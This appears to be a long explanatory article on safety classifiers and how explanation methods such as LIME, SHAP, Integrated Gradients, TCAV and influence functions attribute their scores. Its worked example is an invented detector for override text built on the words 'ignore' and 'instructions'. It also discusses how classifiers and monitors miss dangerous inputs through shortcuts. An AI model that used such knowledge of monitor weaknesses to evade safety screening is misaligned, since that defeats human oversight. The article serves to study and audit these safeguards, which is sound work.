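# Explaining Safety Classifiers: What Explanation Methods Can and Cannot Show About a Learned Predictor of Danger

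## What is a safety classifier, and what does it mean to explain one?

A safety classifier is a trained model that gives an input a danger score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The input may be a question typed to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, a plan that an AI agent is about to carry out, a patient's hospital record, or one second of readings from a motion sensor on a construction worker's belt. Depending on the system, the software responds to a flag by blocking the message, asking a person to confirm the plan, or alerting a nurse. The people who build and audit these systems often want to know why the classifier flagged a particular input, and researchers have developed many explanation methods to answer that question.

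### From input to flag

A classifier computes its score from features. A feature is anything in the input, or in a model's internal representation of it, that the classifier can use, such as a word, a sensor reading, or the number of files a plan would delete. Training adjusts how much each feature counts until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, a traditional classifier never receives the safety policy, only examples that people labelled under it. The classifier can therefore learn to rely on any feature that separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, even if that feature is unrelated to the policy.

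In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, squeezed to lie between 0 and 1:

$$z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{flag if } s > \tau$$

Here the $x$ are the features, the $w$ are learned weights, $b$ is a constant, $s$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold. Larger models perform millions of other operations first, but many of these models end with the same kind of weighted sum.

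A classifier can make two kinds of error: flagging something harmless (a false positive) or passing something dangerous (a false negative). As *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) observes, a guard can eliminate false negatives by blocking everything, or false positives by passing everything. The classifier's threshold sets the trade-off between the two errors.

A hospital example shows how steep the rate can be. Schulte-Althoff, Krappen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, trained a model on the records of a large German university hospital to predict which patients would fall. At a threshold of 0.50, about 81% of its alerts were right, but it caught only about 16% of the patients who fell. At 0.08 it caught 67% of them (1,450 of 2,164), at the price of 9,139 alerts, of which about 16% were right. The false alarms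 hit only about 4% of the patients who never fell. Those patients outnumber the fallers by 85 to one, however, and that is enough to swamp the true alerts. (These figures draw on the record of a whole hospital stay. A version restricted to the first 24 hours caught 10% of fallers at the same threshold.)

No fact about the model determines where the threshold should be. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues argue for leaning towards more alerts, because a bed alarm does little harm compared with a broken hip. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, favour fewer alerts when screening requests to Google's chatbot for help with cyberattacks. Because real attacks are very rare in that traffic, they weight a false alarm on ordinary use ten times as heavily as a missed attack. But they weight a false alarm less than a miss for harmless security questions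 that resemble attacks. The threshold also matters to anyone reading an explanation, because most explanations are of the score, not the decision to alert. A fall score of 0.20 has the same explanation whether or not it is high enough to trigger the hospital's alert.

### Four kinds of classifier

Fine-tuned text encoders are language models that turn text into vectors of numbers rather than generating text. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a current example, LEG, in sizes of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. The encoder produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), a pooling layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a linear layer classifies the average as "safe" or "unsafe". A second linear layer labels the words that are supposed to justify the verdict.

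A probe is a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations, the vectors that the larger model already computes when it processes text. Kramár and colleagues take these vectors from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest probe multiplies each token's vector by learned weights and averages the results. This works badly when a very long document contains a short malicious request, because averaging dilutes the request's effect on the score. The probe they selected instead scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score.

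Other classifiers work on a short table of numerical features that engineers designed by hand, instead of on text or activations. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that use software tools, and the monitor includes a classifier of this kind. It describes an agent's plan by nine features, including the plan's length, its estimated cost, and whether any step is irreversible or touches sensitive data. A logistic regression, which is the weighted sum above, turns the nine numbers into a risk score. NEXUS combines this score with fixed rules. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, NEXUS blocks it when the score is 0.75 or more and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. The choice of features limits how well such a model can do. On AgentHarm, a benchmark where harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools, NEXUS did no better than the rules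 alone, because the tasks differed in the intent behind the request and none of the nine features records intent.

The same design also works for physical danger, usually with decision trees instead of the weighted sum. *Machine Learning-Based Framework for Pre-Impact Same-Level Fall and Fall-from-Height Detection* (Yuhai, Cho and Mun, 2025) computes 153 statistics from each window of data from a waist-worn motion sensor and uses a tree-based classifier to detect a construction worker's fall before impact.

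Guard models are full language models that write their verdict as text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A developer can change the policy by rewriting it, without retraining the model, whereas a text encoder or a probe would need new labels and new training.

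### Why so many of them are small

Classifiers that don't reason in writing are used mostly because they cost less and run faster. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) timed two guards for text and images. The one that reasons in writing produced about 238 tokens and took about 10 seconds per verdict, while the one that returns only a label took 68 milliseconds. LEG needs 8 to 15 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and NEXUS about a fifth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor. An airbag worn by a construction worker takes about 130 milliseconds to inflate. In the experiments of Yuhai and colleagues, falls on level ground were detected 402 milliseconds before impact on average, so ten seconds of reasoning would be too slow to trigger the airbag in time.

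Probes need even less compute, because they reuse activations the language model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use over 10,000 times less compute than a language model doing the same job. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate a saving of about a million-fold for theirs. But with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, their best probe caught only 43% of the conversations it was meant to catch, while the best language model caught 55%.

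Developers therefore often have a small classifier screen everything and pass the doubtful cases to a large one. OpenAI does this with its reasoning guard, which has still used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error rate by having a probe refer about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either the probe or Gemini alone, though their error bars are wide.

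The evidence is mixed on whether small models are also worse. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a guard on the same data with and without written reasoning and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy, with the caveat that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. However, *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which presents a family of small encoders, acknowledges that large guard models are still better at handling chatbot replies, transfer between languages, and ambiguous cases that need a long context.

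Many safety decisions are made by models that return a number or a label but no reasons, so anyone who wants reasons has to extract them.

### Three questions inside one "why"

"Why did it flag this?" can mean at least three different things.

A person who asks for an explanation of a safety classifier may want to know what moved a particular score. That question is about a computation, and anyone with access to the model can in principle answer it by changing the input and running the model again. The person may instead want to know what is dangerous in the case at hand. That question is about patients, tools or chemicals, and a model's weights are at best indirect evidence about those. Or the person may want to know whether to rely on the classifier next month, on inputs unlike its training data.

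The hospital model shows how much the answers can differ. Nursing documentation was missing for 76% of patients, so Schulte-Althoff and colleagues checked whether its mere existence helped to predict falls. When they took a model without any nursing data and added only whether documentation existed, its area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of accuracy on rare events, for which guessing would score about 0.012 here) rose by 0.024 from 0.273. Adding the contents of the assessments raised it by a further 0.067. An explanation that listed the existence of a form as contributing to the prediction would therefore be correct, even though filling in a form doesn't cause falls. Presumably nurses document more about patients who already worry them.

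That explanation also would not predict how the model performs on later patients. The researchers had to test a version on data from a later period, where the threshold of 0.08 caught 55% of fallers instead of 67%. The gap between training data and actual use is wider for the construction classifier. The falls in its training data came from healthy volunteers aged 21 to 34, who threw themselves onto mats, and from a 10-kilogram dummy on a winch. Explaining every score the classifier produces would not show whether a 55-year-old roofer's fall produces the same sensor readings.

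### Local and global explanations

Most explanations of the score are attributions, which give each feature a number for its share of a particular score. A local explanation covers one decision ("this patient's score is high mainly because of a recent head injury"), while a global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour over many decisions.

People often make global explanations by averaging local ones. *Semantic4Safety* (2025), which predicts road risk from street-view images, uses a method called SHAP to split each prediction into a baseline plus one signed contribution per feature. It then ranks the features by the average size of their contributions, ignoring the sign. A feature that matters a lot in a few cases and not at all in the rest will look minor in this ranking.

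Overlap between features can also distort the ranking. In *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026), poor lighting led a global ranking of crash-risk features with a value of 0.159, while rush hour ranked far lower with 0.004. The model's inputs also included the hour of the day and a marker for night, which absorbed the effect of rush hour. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a few features, leaving out the overlapping ones, rush hour came first. A feature's global importance depends on which other features are included, so its low value in the longer list doesn't show that rush hour hardly matters.

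### How to kill a computer process

Faithfulness and plausibility are two standards for judging an explanation, and they are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation reflects what the classifier computes, while plausibility is how closely it matches the reasons a person would give.

Take a harmless sentence that Islam and Surdeanu use as an example, "How to kill a computer process?", and suppose that a classifier flags it. The explanation highlights "kill". Most people would nod at that. Now consider two invented classifiers of the weighted-sum kind, both with a threshold of 0.5:

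| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Weight of "how to" | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Weight of "kill" | +0.3 | +2.5 |
| Weight of "computer process" | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score for the sentence | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Score without "kill" | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Both classifiers give the full sentence the same score, and the highlighted word, "kill", is an equally plausible explanation for both. But it is the wrong explanation for classifier A, which still flags the sentence when "kill" is removed. A reacts to the opening words, which perhaps occurred more often in the unsafe half of its training data, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful. Written reasons can be unfaithful too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language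 that does not reflect the policy they are supposed to apply.

For classifier B, highlighting "kill" is a faithful explanation, and it reveals a defect that should worry B's owner. B reacts to the word no matter what is being killed, so it will routinely block harmless questions from programmers. It will also pass "How to poison my neighbour's dog" with a score of 0.33 (if the remaining words carry no weight).

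The defect is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't reliably linked to danger. Shortcuts easily get into training data. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write examples of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, but had to filter out samples dominated by telltale words such as "minor" and "trivial", which a classifier could otherwise have learned to count.

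Faithfulness and plausibility also need different tests, and Islam and Surdeanu ran both on LEG. For faithfulness, they masked the words LEG had marked as unsafe and classified the prompts again. With the 86-million-parameter version, trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, masking the top word cut the F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) from 86.5 to 66.7, and masking three words cut it to 40.4. The classifier evidently uses those words, although a comparison with masking random words would have strengthened the result. For plausibility, they asked one human expert to mark the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each of three datasets and measured the overlap with LEG's choices, which does not depend on whether the classifier uses the marked words.

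To measure how often LEG stops innocent programmers, which neither test does, Islam and Surdeanu used XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts with violent words. The 86-million-parameter LEG flagged 40% of the harmless prompts when trained on AEGIS2.0 and 5.6% when trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix. The 304-million-parameter version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 1.6%. A reviewer who sees "kill" highlighted in one flagged sentence can't tell from that which of the three classifiers flagged it.

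## How do explanation methods decide which features mattered?

Explanation methods work by comparison. An analyst changes part of the input, adjusts the model's internal activations, or estimates the effect of different training data, and attributes the resulting difference in the score to that change. Dividing the credit is hard when several features act together.

A weighted sum doesn't raise this difficulty. In the two invented classifiers that flagged "How to kill a computer process?", removing "kill" lowers $z$ by the weight of "kill", whatever the other words are. Real classifiers also react to combinations. So take a third invented classifier, which screens text for attempts to override a chatbot's orders and looks at only two words:

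$$f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.5AB$$

$A$ is 1 if the text contains "ignore" and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is defined the same way for "instructions". A text with neither word scores 0.1, one with only "ignore" 0.3, one with only "instructions" 0.2, and one with both 0.9. More than half of that 0.9 comes from the product term, which contributes only when both words appear. The methods below produce different numbers for this classifier, even though we know exactly how it computes its score.

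### Deleting one feature at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out deletion, which scores the full input, removes one feature, scores the input again, and credits the feature with the drop. Removing "ignore" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, so "ignore" gets a credit of 0.7. Removing "instructions" instead lowers the score to 0.3, for a credit of 0.6.

The two credits add up to 1.3, but the words together raised the score by only 0.8. The extra 0.5 is the product term, which is counted twice because deleting either word removes it. Redundant words cause the opposite error. If a classifier gave 0.9 to any text that contains "bomb" or "explosive", deleting only one of them from a text with both would not change the score, so neither word would get credit.

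Deletion takes little compute, with one run per feature plus one for the full input, and needs access only to the score. With access to the model's internals, the same method can be applied to more than words. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies it to phrases, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) describes the procedure as setting the chosen unit to zero and averaging the relative change in log-likelihood over a whole corpus, which turns a local explanation into a global one. Sometimes erasing a unit improves the model's decisions, which suggests that the model was relying on something it should have ignored.

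### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

Deletion uses only versions of the text with one word missing. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also uses versions with many words missing and fits a small linear model to the classifier's scores on all of them.

For text, the procedure starts by listing the words in the input. LIME picks at random how many words to keep and which ones, removes the rest, runs the classifier, and repeats this $N$ times. It weights each altered text by its closeness to the original, using $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. A regression that drives weak coefficients to zero then selects $K$ words, and an ordinary weighted regression on those words minimises

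$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z'$ is the list of 1s and 0s for the words kept and removed, and $g$ is the linear model. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The two-word classifier has only four possible texts. Suppose the sample contains each equally often. If all four have the same weight, LIME's coefficients are 0.45 for "ignore" and 0.35 for "instructions". If each missing word halves a text's weight, they are 0.53 and 0.43. As the weight concentrates on texts close to the original, the coefficients approach the deletion credits, 0.7 and 0.6. The coefficients therefore depend on $\sigma$, a setting unrelated to the classifier.

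The linear model also fits imperfectly. With equal weights, it predicts 0.775 for the full text instead of 0.9, because no sum of separate word effects can reproduce the product term. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no faithful linear explanation exists, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. They add that a list of present and absent components can't express every behaviour. For example, a classifier might label photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, which no patch of the image carries by itself. A text classifier that reacts to word order would cause the same problem.

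LIME uses only the classifier's scores, but it has to run the classifier many times to produce an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while one explanation of a large image network took about ten minutes. Islam and Surdeanu ran LIME on an ordinary prompt classifier to compare it with LEG, using 1,500 altered versions of each prompt and keeping 25 words in each explanation. At about 8 milliseconds per run, this takes about 12 seconds per prompt if the runs are sequential.

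Because the sample is random, a second run can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their method as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists met the problem of shared credit long before machine learning did. If several players earn a payoff together, and each player's contribution depends on who else is playing, how should they divide it? The Shapley value is one solution. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a convenient description: put the players in a random order, add them one at a time, credit each with the change when it joins, and average over all orders. As a formula,

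$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of players, $S$ is the group already present when $i$ joins, and $v(S)$ is what that group earns. For a classifier the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are "on".

Two words can be added in two orders. If "ignore" is added first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. If it is added second, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. The average is 0.45. For "instructions" the gains are 0.1 and 0.6, with an average of 0.35. The two credits add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9, because each word receives half of the product term.

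Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea and several existing methods, including LIME, into one framework, which they named SHAP. Their central result concerns explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. Only Shapley values, they prove, have all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the credits plus a base value equal the score.
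- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets nothing.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or as much as before, whatever the other features are, its credit does not fall.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that two inputs with identical SHAP values must receive the same prediction, because local accuracy means that the values and the constant base determine the score. LIME does not guarantee this.

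Exact computation quickly becomes too expensive. A 20-word prompt has $2^{20}$, or about a million, versions with some words on and others off, and at 8 milliseconds each they would take more than two hours. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values from a sample. Their method, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression without the limit on the number of words and with different weights:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

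Here $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is how many of them are on. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly on both. Among the other versions, those with almost all or almost none of their words get the most weight. In a ten-word prompt, a version with one word left gets 70 times as much weight as a version with five. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall with distance from the original.

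Like LIME, Kernel SHAP treats the classifier as a black box. Weighted-sum classifiers such as the logistic regression in NEXUS don't need sampling. If their features are independent, the Shapley value of feature $j$ on the scale of $z$ is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$.

### Integrated Gradients

An analyst who can see inside a neural network can use less computation by taking the gradient of the score. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all features.

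A raw gradient can mislead when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise, even though it caused all of it. Safety classifiers are prone to this problem on their clearest cases. If the score comes from a logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, it is nearly flat at 0.999, so the gradient is tiny for every word in a blatantly dangerous prompt.

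Integrated Gradients avoids the flat spot by collecting gradients along the whole way from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the two-word example, the reference is the empty text, and the values for both words rise from 0 to 1 together. (A word can't be 40% present, but the formula for $f$ accepts any value.) The gradient for "ignore" is $0.2 + 0.5B$, which rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 along the path and averages 0.45. The gradient for "instructions" rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and averages 0.35, and both averages match the Shapley values found earlier.

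The two methods match here because of the classifier's form. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree whenever the score is a sum of products of distinct features, and can differ otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference values are both 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with the value 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

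The original integrated gradients paper lists a set of properties that only this method was supposed to satisfy, but the proof needed repair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove that the method is unique under different sets of axioms.

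A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations, regardless of how many features the input had, though a translation model took up to 1,000. To check the approximation, an analyst adds up the credits and compares the total with the difference between the score at the input and the score at the reference. If the two don't match, the analyst adds more steps. In the two-word example, ten steps give credits of 0.475 and 0.375, which add up to 0.85, while the true difference is 0.8. With 100 steps, the sum is 0.805.

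### The reference changes the answer

Every credit so far has explained why the text scores 0.9 and not 0.1, the score of an empty text. But a security team doesn't receive empty texts. Suppose its ordinary traffic contains "ignore" in half of all messages and "instructions" in half of them, independently. A word that is "off" is now a word that may or may not be there, so $v$ becomes an average over this traffic:

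- With neither word known, the average score is $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.375$.
- With "ignore" present and the other word random, it is $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.6$.
- With "instructions" present and the other word random, it is $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.55$.
- With both words present, it is 0.9.

If "ignore" comes first, it adds $0.6 - 0.375 = 0.225$, and if it comes second, it adds $0.9 - 0.55 = 0.35$. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.2875. For "instructions", the gains are 0.175 and 0.3, so its value is 0.2375. The two values add up to 0.525, the difference between 0.375 and 0.9.

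*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) contains a proof that computing the values against each reference text separately and then averaging them gives the same result. "Ignore" gets 0.45 against the empty text, 0.7 against a text with only "instructions", and 0 against each of the two kinds of text that already contain "ignore". The average of these four values is 0.2875.

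The credit for "ignore" has fallen by more than a third, even though the classifier and the text are the same as before. Both values are correct because an attribution explains a difference between this input and one or more others, and it means little unless the reader knows which others were used. If a hospital analyst compares an 85-year-old patient only with other 85-year-olds, age gets no credit for a high fall score, however heavily the model weights it. If the analyst uses patients of all ages instead, age might get the most credit.

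Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for an image classifier. Tables of numbers may have no such reference. A body weight of zero, for example, does not describe a neutral patient. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zero reference can produce counterintuitive credits because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

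The most useful reference for a safety classifier is often the set of inputs the reviewer would otherwise have expected. To find out why one message stood out from the day's traffic, a moderator would compare it with that traffic. An engineer would use the empty prompt to find out how adding a word to it changes the classifier's output.

### When features occur together

Real words and measurements are rarely independent. Suppose "ignore" and "instructions" always occur together, so that half of the messages contain both and half contain neither. The average score is 0.5, which leaves 0.4 to divide.

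An analyst who computes the score with only "ignore" known can draw "instructions" at random, as if the words were unrelated, but this includes texts that never occur in the traffic. Alternatively, the analyst can respect the correlation. "Instructions" is always present when "ignore" is, so the score is then 0.9. Researchers often call these two options interventional (or marginal) and conditional Shapley values, but the names vary. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a third option, which fills in missing features according to a causal model of the data.

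| Reference texts | How missing words are filled in | Average score | "ignore" | "instructions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | Left out | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Each word in half of the texts, independently | At random | 0.375 | 0.2875 | 0.2375 |
| Both words or neither, half each | At random | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| Both words or neither, half each | Respecting the correlation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

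In the last row, the two words get equal credit although the classifier gives them different weights, because the presence of either word implies the presence of the other. If a third word, "previous", occurs whenever those two do but the classifier does not use it, its credit depends on the method. With random filling it gets zero, but if the analyst respects the correlation, each of the three words gets 0.133. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* demonstrates the same effect in a linear model, where an unused feature gets as much credit as a correlated feature that the model uses.

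Researchers disagree about which option is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two camps. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all purposes because, they argue, the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer to preserve correlations between features in risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on inputs that never occur in the real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application.

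Independent replacement seems the better choice for finding out what moved a classifier's score, since it should give no credit to a feature the classifier doesn't use. But with the plan features in NEXUS, it could create a plan that has no steps yet contains an irreversible step, and nobody trained the classifier to score such a plan sensibly. Respecting correlations avoids impossible inputs but adds another source of error. As *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so the analyst has to approximate it, and the explanation then depends on both the classifier and that approximation.

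Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional average, then assume that features are independent as an optional way to simplify the computation. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" alone which version someone used.

### Choices specific to text

An analyst can switch off a numerical feature by replacing it with its average, but words have no average. Instead, the analyst can delete a word, replace it with a mask symbol, or substitute another word. Deletion leaves broken sentences that may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the same may be true of sentences with a mask symbol. A substitute keeps the sentence natural but changes the comparison. If "pause" replaces "kill" in "How to kill a computer process?", the credit for "kill" measures its effect compared with "pause". *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives a similar case, in which other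 place names replace a town's name, and notes that this changes the interpretation.

Integrated Gradients needs a numerical reference. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each word's vector with a vector of zeros, which no actual word has. They defend this choice by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros naturally represents a word with no importance.

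Most text classifiers also read pieces of words rather than whole words. When Islam and Surdeanu applied SHAP to their prompt classifier, they scored each subword and then added up the scores of the subwords that overlapped with each word. This can change the ranking. Suppose a tokenizer splits "instructions" into "instruct" and "ions", and the invented classifier responds to the word only when both pieces are present. Against an empty reference, three features instead of two now share the 0.5 from the product term. "Ignore" falls from 0.45 to 0.367, while the two halves of "instructions" get 0.217 each, or 0.433 together. "Instructions" now ranks first, although the classifier gives every ordinary text the same score as before. Switching both pieces on and off as one unit restores the original values, and *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes this kind of grouping for names that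 span several tokens.

The choice of output also affects the explanation. A guard model assigns a probability to the word "unsafe", and the analyst can explain the logarithm of this probability with a couple of hundred or more calls to the model. Some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so the analyst sees only whether the verdict changes. In the two-word example with a threshold of 0.5, only the text with both words triggers a flag. Shapley values computed from the flag alone are therefore 0.5 for each word, which hides the difference between the words.

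### Testing for a concept

A reviewer may care less about single words than about an idea that many words can express, such as self-harm or medical advice. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for explaining models in terms of such ideas, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and demonstrated it on image networks.

The analyst collects examples of the concept and a set of random examples, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe then learns to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary, $v_C$, is the concept activation vector, and it points from "without the concept" to "with the concept". For each input $x$ of the class under study, the analyst computes how fast the score for that class would rise if the activations moved slightly in this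 direction:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C$$

where $a(x)$ are the layer's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, up to the score before squeezing. The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs for which $S_C(x)$ is positive. In one of the experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "red" mattered for recognising fire engines.

TCAV needs access to activations and gradients but no retraining, and some of the experiments used as few as 30 concept images. Even a random set of examples yields a vector, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. They also sort images by their similarity to the vector to check whether it captures the intended idea. When they sorted striped images by similarity to the "CEO" vector, the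 top ones were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector partly encodes suits.

A TCAV score is the fraction of a class's examples for which raising a concept would raise the classifier's output, regardless of the size of the increase. If the two words of the invented classifier were concepts, raising either one would always raise the output, so both would get the maximum score of 1.0. A concept that raised the output only slightly on every dangerous prompt would also get 1.0. As a global method, TCAV can show that a classifier is sensitive to a concept across a whole class, but not how much the concept contributed to one flag.

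### Tracing a score back to the training data

None of these methods explains where the 0.5 in front of $AB$ came from. The classifier learned it from training examples, and an engineer who wants to correct it needs to know which examples were responsible. The engineer could test this directly by removing one example, retraining, and comparing the scores, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as typically infeasible, since every example needs its own retraining.

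Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) on a test input would change if a training example counted slightly more:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the training example $z$ pulls the model's parameters, and the gradient on the left gives the effect of that pull on the test input. The inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how strongly the other examples hold the parameters in place. Dividing the result by $-n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, gives the estimated effect of removing $z$. A positive number in this formula marks a harmful example, but in *Explaining Black Box Predictions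 and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text classifiers, a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction.

The method needs the training data and full access to the model. Most of the computation comes from $H$, which would have more than seven quadrillion entries for an 86-million-parameter text encoder. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the matrix by approximating its product with the test gradient, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters rather than its cube. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses a further approximation, EK-FAC, to find toxic training examples for language models with billions of parameters.

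The formula assumes that training has reached the single best set of parameters, which is not true of neural networks. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters by removing examples and retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted effects closely matched the actual ones. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation between the two was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples, but this network had only 2,616 parameters.

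Measuring the influence of training examples can reveal the cause of an error that is hard to see in a model's weights. In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the 24 children from the data. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see in the weights because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the marker for being a child. But when Koh and Liang ranked the training examples by their influence on one misjudged child, the four children came first, with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient.

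The ranking is less reliable on harder data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. For one misread handwritten digit, all ten of the training examples ranked most harmful had wrong labels, compared with only three of ten for one misclassified chest X-ray. The paper calls the X-ray result better than chance because only 20% of the training labels were wrong, but ten examples drawn at random would include at least three wrong labels about a third of the time.

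Koh and Liang's estimate holds only for small changes to the model, so it leaves open what happens when a whole group of examples changes. Safety researchers often care about such a group, for instance all the training prompts from one careless annotator. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies how harmful advice in the training data makes a language model misbehave more generally. To measure the effect of a group, the researchers go back to retraining. They filter out the most or least influential examples together and train the model again with 12 different random seeds for each filter.

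## What have explanations revealed about classifiers that read text?

Researchers have applied explanation methods to toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors and classifiers that screen a chatbot's input for attacks. Most report that the classifier reacts to certain words regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. In several of these studies, though, the researchers already suspected those words before they used an explanation method, and the strongest evidence came from testing the classifier on harmless sentences that contained them. An explanation is more useful to a developer when it reveals a shortcut that wasn't already known.

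### A toxicity filter and three explained comments

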